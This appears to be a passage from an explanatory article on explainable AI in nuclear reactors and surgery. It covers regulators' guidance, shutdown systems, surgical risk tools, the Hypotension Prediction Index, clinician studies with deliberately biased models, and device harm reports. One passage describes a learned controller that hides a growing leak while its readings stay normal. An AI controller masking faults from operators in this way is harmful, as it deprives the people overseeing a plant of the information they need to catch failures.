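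Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* reports that in earlier work on PUR-1, an algorithm predicted with 99% accuracy the changes in a measure of how steadily the reactor was producing power. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, since a forecast of "no change" may also be accurate when the reactor is steady. The researchers hope that staff in one control room could eventually monitor many small reactors in remote places. Explanations would then be more important, because the staff would know less about each reactor.

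The Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a five-layer AI system in July 2026 to control reactors from design to decommissioning, according to *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026). American engineers have been more cautious. The nuclear engineer Xingang Zhao predicts that the industry will not let AI "take control" of reactors (American Nuclear Society, *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations*, 2025).

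### What regulators ask for

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They classify uses of AI by how much a failure would affect safety and how independently the system acts. If AI helps to design a safety system, people have time to check its output before anyone relies on it. If it runs a control or protection system, they may not have time to check, so either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the damage.

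The regulators say operators can memorise the logic circuits in today's plants and readily notice their faults, but might distrust every answer from a black box or stop checking its answers altogether. They also say there is no method for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail. They therefore suggest making the rest of the system provide the reliability, for instance by using conventional equipment to keep the AI's outputs within a safe range. They prefer the simplest technology that can do the job, which may mean not using AI at all.

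The paper is not binding and doesn't list permitted uses. A plant that wants an AI aid in its control room would have to work out which existing standards apply and how to cover the gaps. Later that month, the NRC held a public workshop on how its existing rules apply to AI and described it in *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*.

In 2026, regulators, plant operators and developers in an international project reached a similar view after working through a hypothetical case of an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* concludes that explainable AI is essential to support a safety case but insufficient by itself where a failure could seriously affect safety. Participants wanted AI systems to "show their working" in a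 form that others can audit, and they still wanted several independent layers of protection around those systems.

### Whether a shutdown system can replace an explanation

Nuclear plants already have a protection system that shuts the reactor down when certain readings pass fixed limits. It is much simpler than a neural network, and engineers can test it separately. If the protection system can always stop the reactor, perhaps nobody needs to know why a network moved a control rod. This argument was used for PUR-1 and for NASA's F-15, whose limiter could disconnect the network.

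The argument works for a controller if the protection system has its own sensors, the network can't block it or change its limits, and it acts before any damage occurs. Shutting down also has to leave the reactor safe. If the network pushes the reactor to a limit $f$ times a year, and the protection system fails with probability $q$ each time, the rate of dangerous failures is $f \times q$. One such event a year and a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 would mean an average of one dangerous failure every 100,000 years. Nobody can calculate $f$ from the network's weights, but engineers can count shutdowns and remove the network if there are too many. An explanation would help them improve the controller, but safety wouldn't depend on it.

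A large power reactor doesn't fully meet these conditions, because its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and still needs cooling. A reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces nearly 200 just after it stops, and 30 to 40 an hour later.

At Three Mile Island, the protection system shut the reactor down within seconds, and emergency pumps started automatically. But a relief valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape. A light on the control panel showed that the signal to open the valve had ended, not that the valve had closed. The operators mistook a high water level in one part of the system for a sign of too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps, and about half of the core melted.

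No neural network was involved, but a network that wrongly ruled out a leak could mislead a crew in the same way, and control rods could not correct the mistake. An explanation such as "no leak, because the valve's signal is off" would have given the operators an assumption to check. That might not have been enough, because they attributed a high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve to a small leak they already knew about. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) notes that operators' actions played a significant role in past severe accidents, and describes growing interest in fast learned models that could support decisions during such an accident. The reactor has usually shut down by then, so shutdown can't protect a crew from a model's bad advice.

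A learned controller can also hide a fault while every reading stays within its limits. SINTEF (2024) describes automation that pursues its own goals without information about failures in the plant. For example, a controller might hold the water level in a tank steady by opening the inlet valve further as a leak grows. The protection system doesn't act because the level is normal, and the crew may not notice the leak until the valve is fully open. A display showing "inflow is 20% above normal for this power" would reveal the leak much earlier, without anyone having to interpret the network's weights.

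Needless shutdowns are another problem. The Canadian, UK and US regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which then stops unexpectedly more often. Each time, the reactor may have to shut down too. If this raises the number of shutdowns from one a year to ten, the protection system has ten times as many chances to fail. Each lost day also costs a 1,000-megawatt plant nearly $1 million at $40 per megawatt-hour. The engineers who approve the maintenance schedule have time to ask why the system recommends skipping an inspection. If the reason is that a part has never failed, they can point out that the inspections may be why it lasted.

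## Support for surgeons and anaesthetists

A surgeon deciding whether to operate on an emergency patient may have an hour to study a prediction. An anaesthetist whose patient's blood pressure is falling has two or three minutes, and a surgeon cutting next to an artery has almost no time. Researchers can also get better evidence in hospitals than in cockpits or control rooms, because they can randomly assign patients to care with or without an AI system and compare the outcomes. Several groups have done this, but they mostly tested the predictions, not the explanations that come with them.

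### A readable tree before the operation

POTTER is a smartphone program that estimates an emergency patient's risk of death or complications in the 30 days after surgery. Most older calculators add up points, so a given illness raises the risk by a fixed amount whatever else is wrong with the patient. POTTER uses decision trees instead. As *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections* explains, each answer determines the next question, so a kidney problem might count heavily for one patient and never come up for another.

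*Surgical Risk Is Not Linear* (2018) describes how the developers built the trees from the records of 382,960 American patients and tested them on patients from a later year. Predicting death took 4 to 11 questions. The last column below shows how often, given one patient who died and one who survived, each method rates the survivor as the higher risk.

| Method | AUC for predicting death | Pairs in the wrong order |
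|---|---|---|
| POTTER | 0.916 | 8.4% |
| American College of Surgeons calculator | 0.898 | 10.3% |
| Emergency Surgery Score | 0.891 | 10.9% |
| American Society of Anesthesiologists grade | 0.874 | 12.6% |

Later tests of POTTER mostly gave similar results. In a study of 361 emergency abdominal operations at two academic hospitals, summarised by the American College of Surgeons, about a quarter of the patients died and POTTER scored 0.90. But it scored only 0.80 among 29,366 patients aged 65 and over. Age is a strong predictor of death after surgery, so patients are probably harder to rank when all of them are old.

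*Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models* reports that POTTER's trees have hundreds of decision points, which make it hard to understand how the model as a whole arrives at a score. But a surgeon can read, in under a minute, the questions that led to one patient's score and check each answer against the chart. The same paper notes that random forests, which nobody can read, are still more accurate.

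The path shows the surgeon which past patients this one resembles, and the score reflects how many of them died. All of those patients had an operation, so the data, like the pneumonia records, reflect outcomes after treatment. POTTER therefore can't predict what would happen if the surgeon didn't operate, which may be what the family of a very frail patient most needs to know.

### Warnings of low oxygen, with reasons

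Under general anaesthesia, a patient's blood oxygen can drop within minutes, and the usual monitor shows the drop only once it has begun. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) presented Prescience, a program that predicts a drop in the next five minutes and displays its reasons. Prescience combines many decision trees, so it isn't a neural network, but it draws on 3,905 features at each moment of an operation, too many for anyone to read the model. The data came from 53,126 operations at two hospitals.

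In one example, the patient's odds of low oxygen are 2.4 times the normal level. The display breaks this down into factors:

$$0.75 \times 1.4 \times 1.9 \times 1.2 \approx 2.4$$

A normal pulse multiplies the odds by 0.75, shallow breaths by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9, and everything else together by 1.2. These factors are Shapley values in a form that is multiplied instead of added. The anaesthetist can't change the patient's weight during the operation but can respond to the shallow breaths by making them deeper.

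Lundberg and colleagues replayed recorded operations to five anaesthetists and asked them to estimate the risk, with Prescience's help in about half the cases. The estimates covered 198 cases at the start of an operation and 523 in the middle of one. The table gives the AUC of the estimates.

| Task | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict low oxygen at any time in the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
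| Predict low oxygen in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Prescience clearly improved the anaesthetists' estimates, but it is unclear from the experiment whether the reasons contributed, because the display always gave them together with the prediction. A third condition with only the prediction would have separated the two effects. An anaesthetist who simply copied the prediction would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, which is better than the group did with both the prediction and the reasons. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the anaesthetists departed from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

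The reasons might still help an anaesthetist choose a treatment, which seems to be the display's best use. But the participants only estimated risks and did not choose treatments.

Lundberg and colleagues estimated that anaesthetists could foresee 30% of these events with Prescience, compared with 15% without it. They assumed the 15% figure and extrapolated the 30% from their experiment. By their estimate, this would mean 2.4 million more events foreseen across the 30 million operations a year in the US. They also estimated that drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control account for about 20% of the predicted risk, so anaesthetists can't always prevent an event they foresee.

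The team had added reasons partly because anaesthetists asked for them. The University of Washington quotes them as "not really satisfied" with a prediction alone. Nine years later, Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, found that prediction models generally outperform older scores but remain largely unused at the bedside. They listed the shortage of prospective trials among the critical gaps.

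### How the choice of cases flattered a blood pressure index

Low blood pressure (hypotension) during surgery is associated with later damage to the kidneys and heart. The Hypotension Prediction Index, from the American company Edwards Lifesciences, was the first AI product on the market to predict hypotension, according to *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*. It predicts whether the patient's *mean arterial pressure*, the average over a heartbeat, will fall below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute. The index runs from 0 to 100 and gives an alarm at 85.

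*Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* reports that the index predicted 92% of events five minutes ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 8% and an AUC of 0.97. The index uses logistic regression, a type of model that people can normally understand by reading its weights. But its developers chose its 23 inputs from more than 2.6 million combinations of pressure-wave measurements, and Edwards keeps the details secret. The index is therefore hard to explain mostly because of this secrecy, not because information is spread across many weights, as it is in a neural network.

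Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, questioned published results in which the index, at one alarm setting, appeared to catch more than 60% of events with no false alarms. *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, an editorial in the same issue, calls such accuracy unlikely in an operating room, where blood pressure can fall because of bleeding or something the surgeon does.

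Enevoldsen and Vistisen traced the result to how the developers had chosen their cases. For cases followed by low pressure, the developers took readings from 5, 10 or 15 minutes beforehand, whatever the pressure was then. For cases not followed by low pressure, they took the middle of half-hour stretches in which every reading was above 75. Any reading below 75 in the data therefore came before low pressure.

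Suppose a patient's pressure is 72 on a hundred occasions, and low pressure follows on 18 of them. In an operating room, an alarm at 72 would be right 18 times and wrong 82 times. But the developers' method excludes the 82 false alarms, because it counts only stretches that stayed above 75 as free of low pressure. The alarm is then tested only on the 18 occasions when low pressure followed, so it appears to be right every time.

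The model had been trained on the same cases, so Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspected that it had learned to rely almost entirely on current blood pressure. They compared the selection of cases to removing everyone under 60 from a study's healthy group. A model could then predict illness for every patient under 60 and always be right. Most later studies of the index had either chosen cases in the same way or not explained how they chose them. One study that avoided the problem found an AUC of 0.77, though from only 77 events.

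### The maker's reply

Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) defended the index in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. Five of the fourteen authors work for Edwards, and most of the others have taken fees from it. They reanalysed data from 2,022 patients by going forward through more than four million readings and checking what followed each one. The index's AUC at five minutes fell from 0.957 to 0.923, which they still considered excellent, but current blood pressure alone had an AUC of 0.932 in the same analysis.

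Davies and colleagues denied that the index simply repeats the pressure. None of its 23 inputs is the pressure itself, and when the pressure was 75, the index ranged from 7 to 98. They also called the high score for pressure a statistical effect, since pressure must pass through 70 to reach 65. Heart rate "predicted" its own future values even better.

That may well be true, but an alarm that exploits the effect is just as useful to an anaesthetist. An index that closely follows the pressure benefits from it too. Their most practical objection was about overtreatment. In their data, only 18% of readings of 72 were followed by low pressure within 15 minutes, so doctors who treated every one would give drugs needlessly 82% of the time.

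The index has the same weakness. In *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues followed 100 patients and found that 31.9% of the index's alarms were correct, compared with 32.9% for a simple alarm set at a mean arterial pressure of 72 mmHg. An alarm set at 73 mmHg agreed with the index 97% of the time.

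Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, seemed at first to find an advantage. In 91 patients, they compared several kinds of alarm, all of which missed about 3% of events or fewer:

| Alarm | Average warning before low pressure | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 55.6% |
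| Index at 85 or more | 2.4 minutes | 30.6% |
| Pressure below 70 | 1.8 minutes | 32.1% |
| Pressure below 72 | 2.2 minutes | 27.3% |
| Pressure below 75 | 3.5 minutes | 20.5% |

The first row's much better results came from its 40-second wait, which filters out brief dips, and not from machine learning. When Rellum and colleagues made the pressure alarms wait 40 seconds too, the differences largely disappeared.

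These researchers worked out what the index mostly does without seeing inside it. They read how its developers had chosen the cases and compared its alarms with those of a much simpler alarm. Under Rudin's milder rule, anyone who introduces a black box should report how well interpretable models do on the same task, so the developers would have had to make that comparison from the start. An honest explanation of most alarms would probably have been that the pressure was 72, which the anaesthetist could already see on the monitor.

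### Whether patients did better

*Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* reports an encouraging early randomised trial in which patients whose anaesthetists used the index had a median of 8.0 minutes of low blood pressure, compared with 32.7 minutes under standard care. But damage to the kidneys and heart matters more to patients than how long their blood pressure was low.

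Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, tested care guided by the index in a trial of 917 patients at 28 hospitals. When the index passed 80, staff used further measurements to work out why the patient's blood pressure was likely to fall, then chose fluids or drugs to treat that cause. The measurements gave a kind of explanation, but of the patient's circulation rather than the model. Moderate or severe kidney injury affected 6.1% of patients whose care was guided by the index and 7.0% of those who had standard care. Complications of any kind affected 31.9% of the index group and 29.7% of the standard care group.

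The trial is inconclusive on kidney injury, as its results are compatible with anything from a 46% fall in risk to a 49% rise. Its researchers also didn't record whether staff had followed the plan. Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*, then combined eight trials with 1,534 patients. Using the index reduced low blood pressure but had no clear effect on kidney injury (odds ratio 0.85, with a 95% range from 0.64 to 1.13), complications, deaths or time in hospital.

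The index may not be the problem. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) describes two other trials of more careful blood pressure management. One gave 1,142 patients either individual pressure targets or routine care, and the other adjusted treatment to each patient's predicted risk of low pressure. Neither improved outcomes. Low pressure may often be a sign that a patient is doing badly more than a cause of it. If so, even a perfectly accurate and fully explained prediction would do little good.

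*Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index* (2026) describes a trial that Dutch researchers designed to test whether a plain pressure alarm is at least about as good as the index at preventing low pressure. If it is, hospitals could get the same benefit from a readable rule with one number in it.

### Coloured zones and spoken instructions

In keyhole gallbladder surgery, the most feared error is cutting the main bile duct after mistaking it for the smaller duct that leads to the gallbladder. In 2022 Madani and colleagues presented GoNoGoNet, a neural network that colours the surgeon's video to mark where it is safe to cut and where it isn't. They trained it on images from 290 operations, on which expert surgeons had drawn the safe and unsafe zones.

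A coloured zone doesn't explain why the network marked an area as safe, so a surgeon who thinks the area is dangerous has no reasoning to check. Mascagni and colleagues' approach is easier to interpret. One of their networks labels the anatomy, and another uses those labels and the image to judge whether the surgeon has met the standard safety criteria before cutting. A surgeon who sees the wrong duct labelled knows at once that something is wrong.

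Researchers usually score such systems by how well they agree with experts, because injuries are too rare for a small trial to show whether a system reduces them. If bile duct injuries happened in 4 of every 1,000 operations and a system halved them, a trial would need about 23,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until someone runs a trial that large, agreement with experts is the main evidence, and the network may share the experts' mistakes.

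Robots that carry out surgical steps by themselves are at an earlier stage. In 2025 Kim and colleagues published SRT-H, a robot trained on recordings of people operating the same equipment. Without help, it clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders outside the body. SRT-H has an upper network that takes camera images and produces an instruction in plain English, such as an instruction to grasp a particular duct. A lower network turns the instruction and the images into movements.

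The instruction is more trustworthy than most explanations that language models write, because it helps produce the movement rather than being written afterwards. An engineer can check this by changing the instruction and seeing whether the robot does something else. A surgeon can also correct the robot in words. But the instruction only describes what the robot is about to do, without explaining the choice of duct. The lower network, which controls how hard the robot pulls, is still opaque.

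*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested robots trained by imitation on a smaller job, managing the thread while a surgeon sews, and reported that this was feasible. Such a robot's decisions need less explanation because the surgeon is watching the thread and can take it back.

### Explanations and clinicians' decisions

The best experiment on this question involved doctors on hospital wards, not surgeons. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They first measured the clinicians' accuracy without AI, then showed them all a model's predictions. A randomly chosen half also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had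 influenced the model.

Some of the predictions came from models with a deliberate bias, such as one that gave a high chance of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. These are the changes from the clinicians' accuracy of 73% without AI:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did not undo the harm. With the biased model, they helped by about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the heat maps clearly showed the model's fault. The University of Michigan, where Jabbour worked, says they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

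Taken at face value, the figures still slightly favour the heat maps. If a share $q$ of the predictions were biased in this way, AI would improve accuracy overall when

$$2.9\,(1-q) > 11.3\,q \quad \text{without heat maps, and} \quad 4.4\,(1-q) > 9.1\,q \quad \text{with them}$$

The limit on $q$ is about 20% in the first case and 33% in the second. But a hospital would gain much more by finding and removing the bias.

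People did find the fault in the pneumonia project, where they could read a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. They had time to discuss this general rule and were trying to decide whether the model was fit for use. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw a coloured patch on one patient's X-ray while trying to diagnose that patient. Explanations seem better at exposing hidden faults when they are used by people checking a model than by a busy doctor. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that, before the study, official guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased AI, although nobody had established that they did.

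Reviews of the wider research differ on how often explanations help. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnoses and only four reported no change.

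The difference probably comes in part from what the studies compared. Many in the second review measured doctors before and after they received AI help that included explanations. For example, it reports that accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance. As with Prescience, the predictions alone could account for such a gain. The first review counted a decline only when doctors did worse with explanations than with the same kind of AI without them, which is the comparison needed to judge the explanations themselves.

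An average can also hide opposite effects. Some explanations made clinicians trust wrong advice less. Others made them accept more wrong advice, an effect that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox". *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, the published version of the first review, adds that individual clinicians often couldn't reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

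How much an explanation helps seems to depend on its form and on the reader's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image they were reading than with typical examples of a disease. In another study it cites, less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts did not gain significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin diagnosis experiments in which explanations made members of the public more likely to follow the AI even when it was wrong, while experienced doctors were less easily swayed. So the people who gain the most from explanations when the AI is right may also be the most easily misled by them when it is wrong.

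### Whether an explanation can justify one decision

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that doctors should not rely on current explanation methods to judge single decisions. Their criticism was mainly of post hoc methods, especially heat maps. A heat map shows which pixels mattered but not why, so the doctor has to supply the reason, usually by assuming that the network relied on what a doctor would have looked for.

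The explanation may also be unfaithful, so a doctor who was unsure whether to trust the prediction must also decide whether to trust the explanation. Ghassemi and colleagues thought explanations were still useful to developers and auditors who study a model over many cases, but they wanted thorough testing instead for decisions about patients.

POTTER's path through the tree is exactly how it reached its score, so a supporter of interpretable models can reply that this argument applies only to post hoc explanation. But the path doesn't justify the score either. A surgeon who accepts an estimated 30% risk of death does so because about 30% of similar patients in the test data died, which would be just as good a reason if a black box had grouped the patients. A faithful explanation can also help the surgeon notice that the group is a poor match, for example because the patient has a rare disease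 that the questions don't cover.

Another reply is that an explanation can give a good reason to reject a prediction even if it can't justify accepting one. If the heat map highlights a label in the corner of the X-ray, the prediction shouldn't be trusted. This seems right in principle, but Jabbour's study shows how easily clinicians miss such clues. Training might help, but we can't tell from the study how much.

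More specific explanations are easier to defend. If Prescience attributes part of a risk to shallow breaths, the anaesthetist can deepen them and see whether the displayed odds fall towards 1.7 (2.4 divided by 1.4). Lundberg and colleagues checked their explanations similarly, by altering a feature and recalculating the output. But this only tests whether the explanation matches the model. Evidence from physiology or a trial is needed to show whether deeper breaths protect the patient.

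A doctor may also face two conflicting explanations of the same prediction. At most one can be the reason to act, and the doctor has no way to choose between them at the bedside. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* describes interviews with Australian critical-care clinicians about this situation, which researchers had previously treated as a technical problem.

### The comparison with drugs

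Ghassemi and colleagues pointed out that doctors have given paracetamol for over a century although nobody fully understands how it works. London made a similar argument using aspirin and lithium as examples. The argument is that if trials are enough to justify using a drug, they should also be enough for a neural network.

Trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index gave hospitals a much better idea of whether acting on its alarms protects patients' kidneys than even a complete list of its inputs and weights could have. But its makers can't tell from the trials what to fix. The alarms might come too late, the treatment might not work, or staff might have ignored the plan, and each problem would need a different change.

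The comparison is weaker in other respects. Unlike a drug, a prediction affects the patient only if someone acts on it. A trial of an AI system therefore tests the staff and the display as well as the model, and the result may not carry over to a hospital where people respond differently. A tablet also contains the same molecule everywhere, whereas a network may receive images from a different camera or records from a hospital with different practices, and its maker can replace it with a new version overnight.

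The largest difference between drugs and AI devices is that drug makers have to run trials. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation, explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require makers of most AI devices to test them on patients. A maker can instead show that its product resembles an older device, including one without any AI. That rule would have to change before doctors could trust black boxes the way they trust paracetamol.

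### What regulators ask of AI devices

In the US, an explanation can affect whether a program counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that advises doctors is exempt from device regulation if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals such as a pressure wave, so a calculator that takes typed answers, like POTTER, is much closer to qualifying than the Hypotension Prediction Index or a network that colours a surgeon's video. In 2022 guidance, the FDA also argued that doctors making urgent decisions do not have time to review the basis for the software's advice.

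When a program is a medical device, regulators ask for information about it more than for a model that people can understand. Under principles that the American, Canadian and British agencies agreed on in 2024, makers should tell users what a device is for, how well it performs, where it fails and, where possible, how it reaches its results. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks makers to describe the model and its data and to report performance in different groups of patients. The EU AI Act's transparency duties don't apply to medical devices yet.

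### Reports of harm

The same Reuters investigation concerns TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its maker added machine learning in 2021. In the three years or so before that, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other problems, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

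Reports of problems with TruDi rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, but this doesn't show that AI caused the injuries. Surgeons may also have used TruDi in more operations, and people may report more problems with a device once it has a reputation for them. The FDA warns that such reports are often incomplete and can't establish the cause of an accident. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

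Recall figures are somewhat more informative because they include a comparison with other devices. According to Tuoi Tre News, researchers from three American universities linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The FDA has lost about 15 of the 40 scientists in the unit that assessed AI for medical imaging.

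A clear warning that the position TruDi displayed was uncertain might have helped a surgeon with an instrument near an artery, because the surgeon could then have stopped to check it against a visible landmark. A list of the features behind TruDi's calculations would not have helped. Investigators need a record of what the system displayed, which software version was running and where the instrument actually was. Without that record, neither the patients nor the company can show whether the AI was at fault.
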